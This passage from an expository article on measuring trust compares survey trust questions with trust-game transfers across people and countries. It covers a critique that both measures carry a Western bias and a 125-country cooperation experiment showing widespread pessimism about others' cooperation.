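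*The determinants of trust* found that giving in the dictator game was the most important correlate of sending, ahead of expected returns, and that altruism was also relevant to the survey answers. Both results differ from those of Ashraf et al., whose students' expectations explained far more of what they sent than kindness did. Perhaps students treat the game more like an investment than the general public does. But those students stated what they expected back from the transfer they had actually chosen, which ties their expectations more closely to the amount they sent.

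Survey answers do not seem to reflect beliefs alone either. Ernst Fehr, in *On the economics and biology of trust*, reports that attitudes to risk and betrayal predict both these answers and behaviour in the game. The Trustlab evidence on risk is mixed. Murtin and colleagues list risk preferences among the significant influences on trusting answers, but the regressions behind the table above show no effect of risk.

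### Agreement between people and agreement between countries

None of this settles whether the two measures rank countries alike. Even if people who give more trusting answers send more than others in their country, countries with more trusting answers may not have higher average transfers. The correlation can also exist between countries but not between people within them.

Suppose survey answers and transfers are unrelated among people in the same country, but their national averages have a correlation of 1. Suppose also that people within each country vary so much that, on both measures, the standard deviation of national averages is only a fifth of the standard deviation among all individuals. If researchers pool everyone from all the countries, the correlation between survey answers and transfers is then 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, even though each measure predicts the other perfectly at national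 level.

Within every country, people who say in surveys that they trust others may send more money in the game, even if the national averages for the survey and the game disagree. This can happen if translators chose a stronger word for "careful" in the survey question in one language than in another.

The evidence that surveys and trust games agree is stronger for countries than for individuals. Carlin and colleagues found a significant correlation between survey trust and average transfers across the 36 countries in their data, but described the evidence on individuals as conflicting. Johnson and Mislin's published review of trust games also found that people sent more in countries with higher survey trust, but did not return a larger share. The result on returns counts against the suggestion from Harvard that survey answers are a good guide to how trustworthy a society is.

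Still, surveys and trust games could agree across countries because both vary with national income. People in richer countries give more trusting survey answers, and Carlin's team found that average transfers in the game also rise with national income. To show that the survey and the game measure the same national trait, researchers would have to find that they still agree among countries with similar incomes, and most countries have too few trust games for that.

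### Is this a Western idea of trust?

Lin and Gelfand argue in *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?* (2025) that the survey and the game share a bias towards WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies, so agreement between them would not be reassuring. In their view, both measures capture only people's readiness to rely on strangers they know nothing about. They say that trust takes another form in societies where people manage risk through lasting ties and mutual obligations, and that researchers who look only for trust in strangers will wrongly call those societies distrustful. They add that over 68 percent of the studies in Johnson and Mislin's survey used people from North America or Europe, which have 17 percent of the world's population.

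The researchers tested the argument by collecting five international data sets on trust and correlating each with features of WEIRD societies. These features included institutional quality, which means effective government, the rule of law and control of corruption, and individualism, measured by an index that uses facts such as family size and divorce rates.

| National measure of trust | Countries | Institutional quality | Individualism | Education |
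|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey trust question | 69 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Belief that others have good intentions | 77 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Trust in strangers, two scenarios | 100 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Trust game, share sent | 35 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.06 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, amount given | 42 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Average | | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.11 |

They also measured how similar each country is to the United States, and found that similarity had a weak average correlation of 0.16 with trust. One of their two similarity measures uses answers to the World Values Survey, which also supplies the trust question. This may partly explain why the measure is most closely related to that question.

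Defenders of the game can point out that any bias the table reveals is mostly in the survey question. Institutional quality accounts for about half of the national variation in survey answers (0.70 squared) but only 8 percent of the variation in transfers. The game's correlations of 0.29 are significant only at the 10 percent level, and transfers show no clear relation with similarity to the United States or with education.

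This pattern may not reveal a bias. Where courts work and officials are honest, strangers have more reason to behave well, and people have more reason to rely on them, so even an unbiased measure of trust in strangers should be higher in those countries. Lin and Gelfand cite an experiment in which people who had experienced simulated institutions that deterred corruption later trusted strangers more in a trust game. The experimenters changed the institutions but kept the same measure, so a biased measure cannot explain the increase.

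Some groups outside the West send more than Western players do. Cameroonian villagers sent more than American students usually do, and Koreans sent the most in Trustlab. Researchers can also name the partner, as they did in Cameroon and Israel, so the game does not have to be played between strangers. Behaviour in the game also has some connection with life outside it. Murtin and colleagues cite a study by Dean Karlan in Peru, where trustworthiness in the game predicted whether borrowers repaid small loans up to a year later.

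These replies answer only part of the criticism. Nearly all the international data come from games between anonymous partners who meet once, so a low average is evidence only about trust in strangers. The Zimbabwean villagers who passed 43 percent might readily lend a neighbour a plough. Calling theirs a low-trust society because of the game would be the mistake that Lin and Gelfand describe.

### One game in 125 countries

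Part of the trouble with national comparisons is that they combine small studies of students under different protocols. *Homo cooperans* (2026), a study in *Science* by the economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk, is based on one experiment with representative samples from 125 countries, covering 101,123 people, or about 800 per country. At that sample size, the margin of error for the difference between two countries is around 5 percentage points, half of what it is for two trust games of average size. A correlation of 0.18 with some national characteristic would be statistically significant across 125 countries, whereas it would have to reach 0.33 across the 35 countries in the trust game data.

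People played a cooperation game, not a trust game, with a partner from the same country, and both chose without knowing the other's decision. Wright (2026) writes in *Cooperativeness* that each person could take $100, or cooperate and take $70. If both cooperated, the researchers added $400, which the news agency Bernama (2026) reports went to measures against climate change. On average, 69 percent of people cooperated, but people expected only 47 percent of others to do so. They underestimated their compatriots' cooperation in 124 of the 125 countries.

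The 69 percent does not measure trust. Cooperating costs $30 whatever the partner does, and the partner's choice affects only the donation. Someone who expects 47 percent of others to cooperate gives up $30 for an expected donation of $188, or 16 cents per dollar donated. Many people would pay that because they care about the climate, and they do not risk a partner profiting at their expense.

The expectations are more relevant to trust. If survey answers largely express beliefs about other people, and people nearly everywhere are too pessimistic, then a low figure such as Turkey's 14 percent need not mean that Turks are unusually dishonest. Dunning and colleagues found the same pessimism among senders in their yes-or-no trust games, but senders in Nairobi predicted almost exactly what receivers returned.

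*Homo cooperans* also reports that, in its representative samples, beliefs about others, views of what people ought to do and personal preferences all influenced cooperation, but the strength of each varied between countries in ways related to their history and culture. Two nations with the same rate of cooperation may therefore cooperate for different reasons, as Ashraf et al. suspected of students in three countries.

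The researchers also gave some participants information that corrected their pessimism, which increased cooperation. The social history in the 1995 experiment hardly changed how much senders passed, but it included many receivers who kept the money as well as those who repaid it.
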